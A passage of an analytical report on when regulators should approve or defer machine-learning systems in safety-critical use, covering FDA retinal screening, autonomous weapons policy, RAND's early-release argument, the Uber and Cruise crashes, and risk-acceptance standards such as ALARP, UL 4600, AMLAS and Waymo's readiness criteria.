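Assessors evaluated IDx-DR without proving anything about its neural networks. They didn't need to because the task is narrow, with one disease, a specified camera and two possible conclusions. Experts with better images can say which conclusion is right, so assessors can check the system's answers against theirs, but they have no such reference for most of what a driverless car sees.

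The error rate that matters is also large enough to measure. To estimate a sensitivity of about 87% to within 5 percentage points takes

1.96² × 0.87 × 0.13 / 0.05² = 174

patients with the disease, and the trial had 198. The difference from aviation lies in the rate that each field has to establish. If a miss were tolerable only once in a million patients, the 3/p rule would require three million diseased patients in a row without a miss.

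A missed case can also often be caught in time, because diabetic retinopathy usually progresses slowly and the patient should return in a year. If each screening were independent, the system would miss fewer than 2 of the 100 diseased patients twice in a row. The real number could be higher, because whatever hid the damage the first time may hide it again. A second screening also helps only the patients who return for it. The trial measured the system's diagnostic accuracy but not whether patients kept their sight.

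A small trial can't reveal rare faults or guarantee the same accuracy at a clinic with different patients. The FDA dealt with some of this by authorising the system only for adults with diabetes who had no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and by telling patients with symptoms such as blurred vision to have a full eye examination.

### Approving updates in advance

The trial tested a fixed version of the software, so any improvement raises the same problem as an update to a driverless car. In 2022, Congress gave the FDA a way to handle this problem, the predetermined change control plan, and the FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024.

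In a plan, the manufacturer lists the changes it expects to make, sets out how it will retrain, test and release the software for each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. If the FDA approves the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes later without a new application. For a retinal scanner, the plan might allow a second camera model only if the updated software reaches at least 85% sensitivity on new images from 200 diseased patients.

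A manufacturer that tries ten new versions on the same 200 patients and releases the best one will probably get a score that is too high, because some versions do well on those patients by luck. For a fair score, it needs to test on new patients or use a test set that its developers can't see.

This works because a retest takes hundreds of patients and perhaps a few months. An aircraft or car maker could write down its planned changes and test methods in the same way, which would help with common errors such as unnecessary braking. But the maker could not demonstrate the death rate again after every update, because each demonstration takes hundreds of millions of miles.

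### Autonomous weapons

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, covers weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The department issued it in 2012 and revised it in January 2023, and that revision was still in force in early 2026. It is departmental policy, so the defence secretary can change it without a vote in Congress, but the department must by law notify Congress of changes within 30 days.

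The directive permits autonomous weapons, but their design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level can vary with the weapon and the situation, and the directive doesn't require a person to approve each shot.

The department must rigorously verify and validate these weapons and test them under realistic conditions, including against opponents who adapt and use countermeasures. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask the operator for instructions, a fallback like those described for aircraft and cars. After software changes, the department must test again that safety features still work.

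Most autonomous weapons also need two senior reviews, one before formal development and one before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both, joined by the under secretary for research and engineering for the first and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second. Some weapons are exempt, such as operator-supervised defences against incoming missiles. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the reviews when the military need is urgent.

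The early review is a good feature because it lets officials reject an idea before the department has spent years and billions on it. But the directive sets no maximum failure rate, and it would be hard to derive one from test results, because in war the opponent chooses many of the situations a weapon faces. A weapon that mistakes a certain heat pattern for a tank may meet that pattern once in 10,000 targets during trials, but on every target after the enemy discovers the fault.

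### What separates the fields

| Field | How rare are the failures that matter? | Is a person involved? | Can anyone undo a mistake? | Who approves before use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | At most about 1 in a billion flight hours for a catastrophe | Yes at Levels 1 and 2, possibly not at Level 3 | Often at Level 1, but not after a crash | An outside regulator |
| Retinal screening | Common: about 1 diseased patient in 8 missed | Yes, but no specialist reads the images | Often, at a later examination | An outside regulator |
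| Autonomous weapons | No published limit | Yes, but perhaps not for each target | No | Senior officials of the department that will use them |

Aviation and medicine decide differently mostly because catastrophic failures in aviation are too rare to measure in advance. The FDA could measure the important errors before it made its decision, so it didn't need to understand how the networks worked. EASA can't do that, so it has kept learned components out of the software where they could cause a catastrophic failure.

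The number of errors a regulator can accept depends on whether they can be corrected later. A sensitivity of 87% is useful in a yearly eye test, because the next test may catch a missed case, but it would be disastrous in a car's pedestrian detector. It would also be alarming in a medical system that decided whether an unconscious patient needed immediate surgery, because that patient might not be assessed again in time.

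Human involvement helps only if the person has the time and information to catch the error. A specialist who sees a patient referred by IDx-DR has time to correct a false alarm, but the clinic staff can't catch a missed case because they aren't trained to read the images.

Approval before use is a weaker check when the organisation that approves a system also wants to use it. The Department of Defense judges its own weapons, often on evidence that outsiders can't see. EASA and the FDA don't sell or operate the products they approve, so they can refuse one without losing anything they need for their own work.

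A driverless car without a safety driver is closest to EASA's Level 3. Its worst failures are rare and irreversible, and no one on board is responsible for preventing them. The UN's road rules require a safety case before approval but don't limit how safety-critical a function a neural network may perform. If EASA's Level C cap applied to roads, neural networks probably could not be solely responsible for detecting pedestrians.

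## What do early deployment and delay each cost?

EASA can keep neural networks out of critical aircraft software without making flying more dangerous, because airliners are already very safe. A similar restriction on cars would leave people to do the driving, and more than 37,000 people died on US roads in 2016. If driverless cars could prevent some of those deaths, waiting for better evidence would also lead to deaths.

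### The case against waiting

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves tried to count those lives in *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 report for RAND. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, describe the model they used. For each year, it estimates road deaths in a future with driverless cars and in one without them. Leaving out some details, the difference is

lives saved = deaths without driverless cars × driverless share of miles × safety margin

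The safety margin is how much lower the death rate per mile is for driverless cars than for human drivers. In a year with 37,000 road deaths, driverless cars that drove 10% of the miles and were 10% safer would save 370 lives. If they drove 80% of the miles and were 90% safer, they would save about 27,000.

Users of the model enter their own assumptions about how fast people will buy the cars and how fast the cars will improve, since the model doesn't predict either. They also choose how total driving grows, how much safer human-driven cars become, whether driverless cars lead people to travel more, and whether a company can upgrade cars it has already sold. Without upgrades, a car that is 10% safer when someone buys it stays 10% safer until it is scrapped.

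RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares releasing autonomous cars when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Early release saved more lives in the long term in all 500 scenarios studied, and in the short term in most. According to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*, it could save thousands more lives over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands more over 30.

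RAND gives two scenarios in detail:

| | Release when slightly safer | Release when nearly perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Year of release | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety margin at release | 10% | About 90% |
| Margin reaches about 90% | 2035 | At release |
| Cars drive 80% of all miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

A rough version of the calculation holds deaths caused by human drivers at 37,000 a year and has both adoption and the early cars' safety rise in a straight line. Early release then saves about 780,000 lives by 2070, and late release saves about 400,000. RAND's totals are higher, partly because RAND assumes that deaths would otherwise grow with travel, but the ratio between the two policies is nearly the same.

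Only 53,000 of the 780,000 lives saved, or 7%, are saved before 2035, while the cars are still improving. The rest are saved later, when early release has put more nearly perfect cars on the road than there would otherwise be. The argument therefore depends much less on the 10% margin than on whether early release speeds up improvement and adoption.

Early release won in every scenario, which is less surprising given that under each policy the cars really are at least 10% safer than human drivers on the day of release. The comparison doesn't cover a regulator who wrongly believes a car is safer.

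During the research, Kalra's husband was president of Nuro, a driverless vehicle company, and he had earlier worked on Google's driverless car project. RAND discloses this and says that neither he nor the companies influenced the report, which was peer-reviewed.

### How well does the argument hold up?

RAND assumes that driverless cars learn from experience on varied roads, so wide use makes them improve faster. But a company can gather experience on varied roads without selling cars. It can employ safety drivers, or run its software in the background while a person drives, as in the shadow operations that EASA has proposed for aircraft.

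Suppose the cars became 90% safer by 2035 without public use, went on sale then, and took 30 years to account for 80% of miles driven. By the rough calculation, they would save 530,000 lives by 2070. Early release would still save more, but the difference would shrink from 380,000 lives to about 250,000. The researchers found that waiting could save nearly as many lives as early release if the cars improved quickly without wide use, but they thought such improvement implausible.

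Verifying the margin is harder. By the formula Kalra and Paddock used, showing that a fleet's death rate is 10% below the human rate would take about 51 billion miles, or 250 years at Waymo's recent pace. A regulator who adopted the 10% rule could not tell which cars met it, at least for deaths. Kalra, who co-wrote both reports, told RAND that researchers still needed a way to know how safe the cars are before people use them widely.

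A defender of early release can argue that a mistake would do little harm at first. If driverless cars drove 1% of US miles and were 10% more dangerous than human drivers instead of 10% safer, they would cause about 37 extra deaths a year. This argument is good if someone notices the mistake before the fleet grows. The real safety margin may also be much larger than 10%, as Waymo's appears to be for injuries, which would make it easier to confirm.

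Counting total deaths can also hide a shift in who dies. Suppose human drivers would kill 800 vehicle occupants and 200 pedestrians, and driverless cars would kill 600 occupants and 300 pedestrians. Total deaths would fall by 10%, but pedestrian deaths would rise by half. The occupants chose to take the risk and benefit from the ride, while the pedestrians did neither.

Defenders of early deployment can point out that pedestrians don't consent to human drivers either, and that delay leaves them exposed to drunk ones. They can also check whether deployment shifts harm onto pedestrians, because Kalra and Groves designed their model to work with other measures of harm, such as pedestrian deaths alone. But that requires separate evidence for pedestrians, and a fleet needs to drive more miles to collect it because pedestrian deaths are only some of all road deaths.

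Kalra largely accepts the objection that a bad crash could turn the public against the technology. She told RAND that a major backlash could halt the industry and cause the greatest loss of life. She concluded that the right time for release is probably when the cars are somewhere between slightly safer than average and nearly perfect, which is more cautious than the report's title suggests. Still, a backlash makes early release worse than waiting only if it delays the cars beyond the date when a cautious regulator would have allowed them.

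### Uber in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with Uber's experimental driving system and a human operator behind the wheel. Uber was testing the car on public roads and had not yet put it into commercial service, but that did not change the danger to the woman.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates serious transport accidents in the United States. The table follows the timeline in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

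| Seconds before impact | What the system did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected the woman and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Changed this to "other" and predicted that she would stay where she was |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle and again predicted no movement |
| 1.5 | Went back to "other" and planned to steer around her |
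| 1.2 | Classified her as a bicycle in its path, recognised an emergency and held off braking for a second |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it never detected that she was walking across the road. It also never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

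The Uber car could have avoided the pedestrian with the sensors it had. At 2.6 seconds before impact, it was still about 48 metres away, and it could have stopped in roughly 42 metres even within Uber's limits on how hard and how suddenly the system could brake. A correct prediction at that moment would have left just enough room to stop.

Uber added the one-second delay before braking because engineers worried that the car would brake violently for hazards that weren't there. They relied on the operator to handle real emergencies, but the system didn't warn her when the delay began. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision, the system was not designed to brake hard to soften the impact. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

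Uber's operator was the main fallback, but she was looking down at her phone. She had looked towards it for about a third of the drive, including most of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and found that Uber's poor safety culture had contributed. Uber had a camera pointing at her, but the NTSB found Uber's oversight of its operators ineffective.

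Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's system was driving, because the two companies thought the systems would interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming its sensors worked perfectly. Its braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and slowed the car to below 10 mph before impact in the other three.

A hazard review that included someone crossing away from a crosswalk would probably have caught the fault in the specification, as would a closed-track test with a dummy and a bicycle. Testing the fallback separately with an inattentive operator would have shown that nothing else was set up to stop the car. None of these checks requires a proof about a neural network. After the crash, Uber made the software keep an object's history when its classification changed, allowed hard braking to reduce the force of an impact,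 and made Volvo's system available again.

Uber's test cars had driven that 11.2-mile route about 50,000 times, or more than half a million miles in total, without exposing the fault in time. This is strong evidence against relying on mileage alone for learning, since repeating a route does little to help engineers learn about a hazard they have left out of the design.

The NTSB also blamed Arizona's weak oversight. According to ETSC's *"Inadequate safety culture" contributed to fatal Uber automated test vehicle crash* (2019), the NTSB called for a federal review before companies may test automated vehicles on public roads. Such a review would have helped in Tempe only if the reviewers had asked what would happen when both the software and the operator missed a pedestrian.

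### Cruise in San Francisco

Cruise, majority-owned by General Motors (GM), was running driverless taxis by 2023. On 2 October that year, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car ran her over and stopped, but classified the crash as a side impact (Fortune, 2024). It then tried to pull over with her pinned underneath and dragged her 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

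A Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian 20 feet while pulling over, which was its fallback. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) explains that the manoeuvre was meant to make the car safer, but the car hadn't detected the person under it. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, the engineering firm Exponent found that the car was wrong about where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her, and where the car itself was. Without these mistakes, it would have made an emergency stop and stayed there.

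*Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) traces the problem further back, to the robotaxi's software, which couldn't recognise that a car in the next lane was about to hit a pedestrian and lost track of her after that collision. While the robotaxi was dragging her, one of its cameras captured part of her legs, but the software didn't detect her.

Cruise would have prevented the dragging if it had required the car to stay still after any collision until a remote worker had checked the cameras. This rule would have worked even though the car misclassified the collision, because the car had still detected one. Better perception might have prevented the whole incident, but the rule is much simpler. The missing check was therefore an analysis of what could go wrong if the fallback moved the car after a crash. A safety driver could also have stopped the car. A car waiting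 for permission to move may block the road, but in this case that would have been far less harmful than the injury.

Cruise made the consequences worse by initially telling some regulators that the car had stopped after hitting the woman, without mentioning that it had then dragged her. Its remote assistance staff seem to have known about the dragging almost immediately, but its crisis team had to work it out early the next morning. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because of the missing information, as Cruise acknowledged.

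Cruise's chief executive then resigned and the company dismissed nine other executives, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Cruise also cancelled its expansion plans and laid off 24% of its staff. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired, blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. Smith (2024) points out that GM is also a client of the firm, and that the firm's report does not cover GM's internal discussions.

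On 10 December 2024 GM announced it would stop funding driverless taxis. It had invested more than $10 billion in Cruise since 2016, according to Reuters' *GM to exit loss-making Cruise robotaxi business* (2024). GM cited growing competition and the cost of expansion.

It isn't clear how much the crash contributed to that decision. KQED's *After Losing Billions, GM Ends Effort to Develop Cruise Robotaxis* presents the decision as a result of the crash and the suspension, but Transport Topics' *GM to Wind Down Robotaxi Operations Championed by CEO Barra* reports that Cruise had been resuming operations and recovering from the crash. A company that was already losing money might have closed anyway, but 14 months of lost expansion can't have helped it compete. The wider industry recovered much better, and Waymo kept growing.

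### Driverless cars and emergency services

The latest problem emerged as fleets grew. On 8 July, NHTSA (2026) wrote to developers about "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other first responders. The cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. NHTSA called this a functional insufficiency and rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases".

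The letter names no company, although The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* says the details point to Waymo, which has the largest fleet. The letter also doesn't give the number of incidents or the miles driven, so nobody can use it to calculate an incident rate or compare the cars with human drivers, who also sometimes block ambulances.

Waymo's crash record is good, but it doesn't include harm that occurs without a crash. If a stationary car delays an ambulance by five minutes and the patient dies, someone has to record the delay and connect it with the car. A safety case that relied on crash rates would omit this hazard unless someone had identified it separately.

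Small trials can easily miss rare problems. Suppose a car obstructs an emergency vehicle once every 500,000 miles. A 50,000-mile trial would have a 90% chance of passing without such an incident, but a fleet driving 4 million miles a week would cause about eight each week.

The companies expanded without first validating their cars with the people affected. Fire, police and ambulance crews could have staged typical scenes on a closed street, with hoses across the road and an officer directing traffic by hand. The companies could also have agreed on a way for those crews to move a car or order it out of an area. These steps would not cover every emergency, but they would have tested situations that any city driver expects to meet.

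Similar faults have appeared in other everyday situations. According to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026), Waymo recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended freeway driving after its cars drove through construction zones at speed. Its cars also repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses. Waymo's engineers already knew that roads have school buses and construction zones, so they could have tested for both in advance. A defender of early deployment could still say that these cases show learning from public use, since the company found the faults and acted.

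Correcting such problems can take much longer than finding them. Mondaq (2026) points out that the NHTSA letter is a call to action and sets no performance standard. A bill introduced in Congress in August would require such a standard within two years of becoming law.

California has moved faster. The Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026) explains that since 1 July 2026 companies have had to answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds and direct their cars out of an area within two minutes of an official message. Another law, signed on 30 September, requires them to send technicians who can move a stranded car. It also allows penalties of up to $10,000 per vehicle for blocking an emergency operation for more than 30 minutes, which is a long delay for someone in a burning building. Most of that law takes effect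 only in July 2028.

### Calculating the value of waiting

A simple formula shows how the costs of deploying and waiting depend on one another. Suppose a regulator can approve a system now or wait T years while engineers finish verifying it. The formula uses these quantities:

- p is the chance that the system is safe.
- B is the benefit per year if it is safe.
- H is the harm per year if it isn't.
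- D is the number of years until somebody detects the harm and stops the system, which is at most T.
- S is the expected lasting cost of a failed launch, such as a loss of public trust.

B, H and S must be in the same unit, for example lives or serious injuries. If the regulator waits, nothing is gained or lost during the T years. If the regulator approves the system, there is a chance p of gaining B every year, and a chance 1 − p of losing H every year until the system stops. Deploying now is better if

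pBT > (1 − p)HD + S

Suppose a system has an 80% chance of being safe. If it is safe, it prevents 100 serious injuries a year, and if not, it causes 400. Verification would take two years, and S is assumed to be zero for now. The expected benefit of deploying now is 0.8 × 100 × 2 = 160 injuries prevented. If it takes half a year to detect the harm and stop the system, the expected harm is 0.2 × 400 × 0.5 = 40 injuries, so deploying is better than waiting. If it takes the full two years, the expected harm is also 160 injuries, and neither choice is better.

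The formula also gives the lowest p at which deploying is as good as waiting, which is HD / (BT + HD) when S is zero.

| Time until the system stops | Expected harm if p is 80% | Lowest p that justifies deploying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 7 | 14% |
| 6 months | 40 | 50% |
| 1 year | 80 | 67% |
| 2 years | 160 | 80% |

A regulator who could reliably detect and stop a bad system within six months would therefore need much less evidence of safety in advance than one who would need two years. Regulators shouldn't treat the 14% in the first row as sufficient grounds for approval, though, because acting on it means approving a system that is probably dangerous, and the figure assumes that the regulator will never be slow.

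D starts when the system goes into service, even if nobody is hurt until later. California suspended Cruise's permits 22 days after the crash on 2 October, but the fault was in the software before the crash, and nobody had noticed it.

D can be shorter when the harm is more common. Suppose a fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving 150 miles a day, is twice as dangerous as human drivers. It would have about eight injury crashes a week instead of the four expected at the human rate in Waymo's comparison. Anyone who collected the reports would see the difference within a month or two. The fleet would also cause about 1.2 deaths a year instead of the 0.6 expected at the national rate, but it could take many years to detect that difference. A regulator can count on a short D for common injuries but should assume D equals T for rare fatal faults.

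A larger fleet shortens D but doesn't reduce the harm before detection. If investigators need to see 20 crashes before they conclude that a system is unsafe, doubling the fleet halves the time this takes, but 20 crashes still happen. Harm then continues while the company and the regulator decide what to do, and the larger the fleet, the more harm each month of delay adds. In the example, with 400 injuries a year, a three-month delay in stopping the system adds 100 injuries. With a fleet twice the size, it adds 200.

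S is the hardest quantity to estimate. In the example, an S of 80 would cut the longest acceptable D from two years to one, and an S of 160 would rule out deployment. GM's $10 billion would be a poor estimate of S for Cruise, because most of that money went into development before the crash and would have been at risk anyway.

The formula counts benefits only during the T years, so it leaves out most of what Kalra and Groves were trying to measure. In their scenarios, nearly all the lives saved come decades after release, because an early start brings forward the time when most cars are driverless. A fairer comparison would weigh that head start against the risk that a failed launch causes a backlash and delays the whole technology by Y years. Launching now then causes an expected delay of (1 − p)Y, while waiting causes a delay of T. With p at 80% and T at two years, launching now causes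 the longer expected delay only if Y is more than ten years. Judging by Waymo's growth since 2023, the Cruise crash delayed the technology by far less than that.

That comparison favours early release only if waiting delays adoption. A two-year delay for one company may make little difference if others are already operating, and the company may use the time to build a better car. Public use can also produce evidence that shortens verification, an effect neither calculation includes.

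Treating a system as either safe or unsafe is another simplification. An autonomous car may be better than human drivers at avoiding collisions at junctions but worse at handling fire scenes, so B and H can both be real at once. It may also help some people and hurt others. Weighing the lives saved against the lives lost assumes that a regulator may trade one group's safety for another's, which many people would reject if those who were hurt had no say.

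Somebody also has to estimate p. The company usually knows the system best, but it also gains the most from approval. In the example, raising p from 50% to 80% extends the longest acceptable D from half a year to two years. Uber and Cruise presumably both believed that their cars were safe enough for the roads they used.

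## When is deferring deployment justified?

Even when regulators know roughly how risky a system is, they have to decide how much risk to accept. Engineers and regulators commonly use four tests for this. A car can pass one test and fail another, and current methods can check only some of the tests' requirements.

### Four tests of acceptable risk

As low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) is a test from British workplace safety law. In a 1949 case about a death in a coal mine, the Court of Appeal held that an employer could leave out a precaution only if its cost was grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

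An assessor can apply ALARP without knowing the crash rate, using rough estimates of what each possible precaution would cost and prevent. Keeping its cars still after any collision would have cost Cruise very little, so omitting that rule would have failed the test. But ALARP sets no ceiling on risk, and a company could take every reasonably practicable precaution and still have a dangerous car. Waiting is also a precaution, and an assessor can weigh its drawbacks with something like the value-of-waiting formula.

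French railways use a test called *globalement au moins aussi bon* (GAMAB), or "overall at least as good", which compares a new system with the one it replaces. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) defines it more strictly, as a requirement to exceed the safety and performance of existing systems. The test is harder to pass when the existing system is safer. A system replacing human drivers who have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, as in Waymo's comparison, could pass after 0.8 million miles without an injury crash, but one replacing driverless software with a rate of 0.67 would have to drive 4.5 million.

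A positive risk balance means that the system causes fewer injuries and deaths than human drivers would. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) turns this into a condition that engineers can check separately for each of three injury levels:

k × the system's rate < the human rate

Setting k above 1 makes the test stricter. With k = 2, Waymo's reported rates would pass for all injuries (1.34 against 3.77) and for serious injuries and deaths combined (0.02 against 0.21). Waymo has not yet driven enough miles to determine whether it would pass for deaths alone.

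The framework excludes collisions that other road users cause and the system cannot prevent. This is reasonable, but someone has to decide which collisions qualify, and the company has an incentive to exclude more of them. The comparison with the human rate is also fair only if that rate excludes the same kinds of collision.

Most automated driving rules use a fourth test, the absence of unreasonable risk. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) finds that the UN's Regulation No. 157 and the EU's Regulation 2022/1426 both use this test with human driving as the baseline. Only the EU regulation ties the baseline to the system's operational design domain. The review also finds it unclear how developers should deal with anything beyond accident statistics.

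No measurement can settle whether a risk is unreasonable, so someone has to break the question into claims that engineers can check. According to Waymo (2025), the industry has no consensus on how to do this.

### Koopman's objections to average crash rates

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, is willing to accept a positive risk balance as a goal but objects to measuring it with a national death rate. In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020), he and Michael Wagner argue that a credible target should also cover injuries, match the conditions in which the car drives, and account for who bears the risk.

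The conditions matter because human crash rates vary between Waymo's cities. A car with 3 injury crashes per million miles would crash less often than the human average across all five cities (3.77), but about 50% more often than the drivers it replaced in Phoenix (1.95). An average can also hide a shift in risk from passengers to pedestrians.

Koopman and William Widen point out in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) that a German transport ministry report proposed a positive risk balance together with other restrictions, such as a ban on choosing crash victims by their personal characteristics. The industry mostly picked out the risk balance, and Waymo and Cruise made it their main public claim about safety.

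NHTSA can demand a recall when a defect poses an unreasonable risk. A good average safety record doesn't rule out such defects, as Waymo's recall over construction zones showed.

If an autonomous car would halve the total number of deaths, that is a good reason not to ban it, but a weak reason to leave a known fault in place. If the car drives dangerously near school buses, the company can keep it away from them until engineers have fixed the problem, and most of the benefit remains. An average can therefore help show whether a system does more good than harm, but not where and when it may operate.

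### UL 4600 and AMLAS

UL 4600, the US standard for autonomous products that Koopman helped write, was first published in 2020 and specifies what a safety case must address. It contains long lists of hazards and common mistakes in safety arguments, and the developer must address each item or explain why it doesn't apply. The developer must also get an independent assessment and choose measurements to take in service that would show if a claim in the safety case was wrong.

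For the campus shuttle, one claim might be that it detects people carrying umbrellas. The matching measurement could be the number of times it brakes late for them. UL 4600 sets no pass mark for driving, so a developer who follows the standard still has to justify the level of risk.

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York, deals with the learned component in more detail. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, illustrate its six stages with a network that detects stop signs:

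1. Engineers work out what the car needs from the network. It must detect a stop sign in its correct location in 95% of video frames within 80 metres, report a sign that isn't there in fewer than 1% of frames, and place signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.
2. They translate this into a score that developers can measure. The network needs a mean average precision, which combines missed, false and misplaced detections, of at least 0.90. It must reach that score across stated levels of rain, fog, glare, lighting, obstruction and damage to the sign.
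3. They check that the images are relevant, accurate, balanced and complete. In the example, the images came from Germany and the car was for UK roads, so engineers had to remove irrelevant signs. They also added artificial images because too few showed heavy rain.
4. They train several networks, record the reason for each choice, and select one.
5. They test it on images that the developers have not used, including deliberately difficult ones such as a partly hidden sign in fog at dusk.
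6. They install it in the car, repeat the tests on the car's own computer, and monitor it in service.

The numbers make the argument easy to question, which is a strength. At 30 frames a second, a false detection rate of 1% would allow 18 false stop signs a minute. That is acceptable only if the driving software waits for several frames to agree, so an assessor knows to check that software next. The stated weather, lighting and sign conditions combine in 1,728 ways, and an assessor can ask which of these combinations have no images.

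In AMLAS, engineers test a network by increasing the fog until the network fails. In an illustrative graph, the network's score falls below 0.90 when the fog setting passes 0.5. Engineers then have to show that fog on the car's roads stays below that level, so they must convert the setting into something they can measure outdoors, such as visibility in metres.

Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need to work out how to define precise metrics, justify the data from a safety perspective and keep the evidence valid during use. They also describe a prostate cancer system that could correctly detect a cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue, a hazard that came to light only during deployment.

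### Waymo's readiness criteria

Waymo has published the criteria it uses to decide whether a new version of its system is ready. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, list twelve:

| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from faults, poor specifications and foreseeable misuse |
| Cybersecurity | How easily an attack could succeed and how much harm it could do |
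| Verification and validation | Whether each requirement has passed its checks, and the risk from those that haven't |
| Collision avoidance testing | Performance against a reference driver when other road users cause a conflict |
| Predicted collision risk | Expected crash rates by severity, compared with human rates |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and stranded cars |
| Rules of the road | How often the car breaks traffic rules |
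| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity | Situations that could cause serious injury, and how often new ones turn up |
| Conservative severity estimates | The worst plausible result of each known bug |
| Risk management | Remaining risks above "very low", and progress in resolving them |
| Field safety | Whether staff can find new hazards in service and suspend operation |

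This list covers much more than an average crash rate. Favarò and colleagues argue that a company needs both overall statistics and evidence of how its system behaves in particular situations, so they agree with part of Koopman's objection.

According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), the company delays a new deployment step if it hasn't established that the system is ready. Managers can also approve a version with limits, such as excluding denser fog, releasing it to the fleet gradually, capping its total mileage, or allowing more miles in one city than another. An internal Safety Board makes the final decision.

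The paper gives no numerical targets, so outsiders can't tell how demanding its criteria are. Favarò and colleagues say that industry and regulators should first agree on what to measure. Single events have blocked releases in the past, but no criterion has formal priority over the others, so good results elsewhere could in principle outweigh a poor result for pedestrians. A regulator could prevent this by making some criteria binding.

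### Six criteria for deferral

UL 4600, AMLAS and Waymo's criteria help a company argue that a system is ready. A regulator also needs grounds for deferring deployment. The table lists six proposed criteria, drawn from the Uber and Cruise crashes and the limits of current methods. No regulator has adopted them as a set.

| Criterion | Reason | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| A severe hazard that no sufficiently ready method addresses | Nobody can tell whether the system is safe or dangerous | For each severe hazard, name the method that would reveal the failure and rate its readiness for this system |
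| No dependable fallback | The learned component will fail sometimes | Cause failures on a closed track and count the unsafe outcomes |
| Exposure that nobody can limit | A mistake can reach many people before anyone reacts | Try to operate the system outside its permitted area, speed and weather |
| Harm that is irreversible or strikes a whole fleet at once | A later correction doesn't help the people already hurt | Ask whether victims could recover, and whether one update or network outage could affect every vehicle |
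| Failures that operation would not reveal in time | Harm continues unnoticed | Calculate how long a system twice as dangerous as claimed would take to stand out in the records |
| Missing evidence that is obtainable within a stated period | Waiting helps only if it produces evidence | Ask for a test plan with a sample size, a cost and a date |

Some of these checks require little testing. If engineers cause 300 failures on a track and the fallback works every time, the 3/p rule supports a claim that the fallback fails less than once in 100 uses.

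A severe hazard that no ready method addresses is sufficient reason to defer the use that creates it. A method addresses a hazard if engineers using it would probably find the failure if it were common enough to matter. The method need not prove an acceptable death rate, because that standard would rule out every new driverless car, including the ones that would turn out to be very safe.

Deferring deployment is also justified if a failure could kill someone and the system has no dependable fallback. A learned component that only chooses the shortest route to a depot doesn't need a fallback.

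The risk of irreversible harm isn't enough to justify deferring deployment, since any car can kill. It is enough when operation also wouldn't reveal the failures in time, because staged deployment would then expose people to the danger without revealing whether the system has those failures. Companies can reduce fleet-wide harm by releasing updates gradually. In a fleet of 4,000 cars, giving a new version to 40 of them first would keep a bad update away from the other 99%.

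Unlimited exposure makes every other doubt about a system more serious, but it doesn't justify withholding one backed by strong evidence. The possibility of gathering more evidence supports deferral only when there is another reason to defer, because engineers can always think of another test that would take three months. If nobody can say how or when the missing evidence will arrive, a regulator that defers the use is in effect refusing it, and should say so.

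### Can deferral become permanent?

Critics of deferral have good reasons to worry that a temporary delay can become permanent. Some evidence comes only from use, so a regulator who insists on having it all in advance will wait forever. New standards also fall behind schedule, as the aviation industry's standard for machine learning has. And the public usually blames a regulator for a crash involving a system it approved, but rarely for crashes that a delayed system would have prevented.

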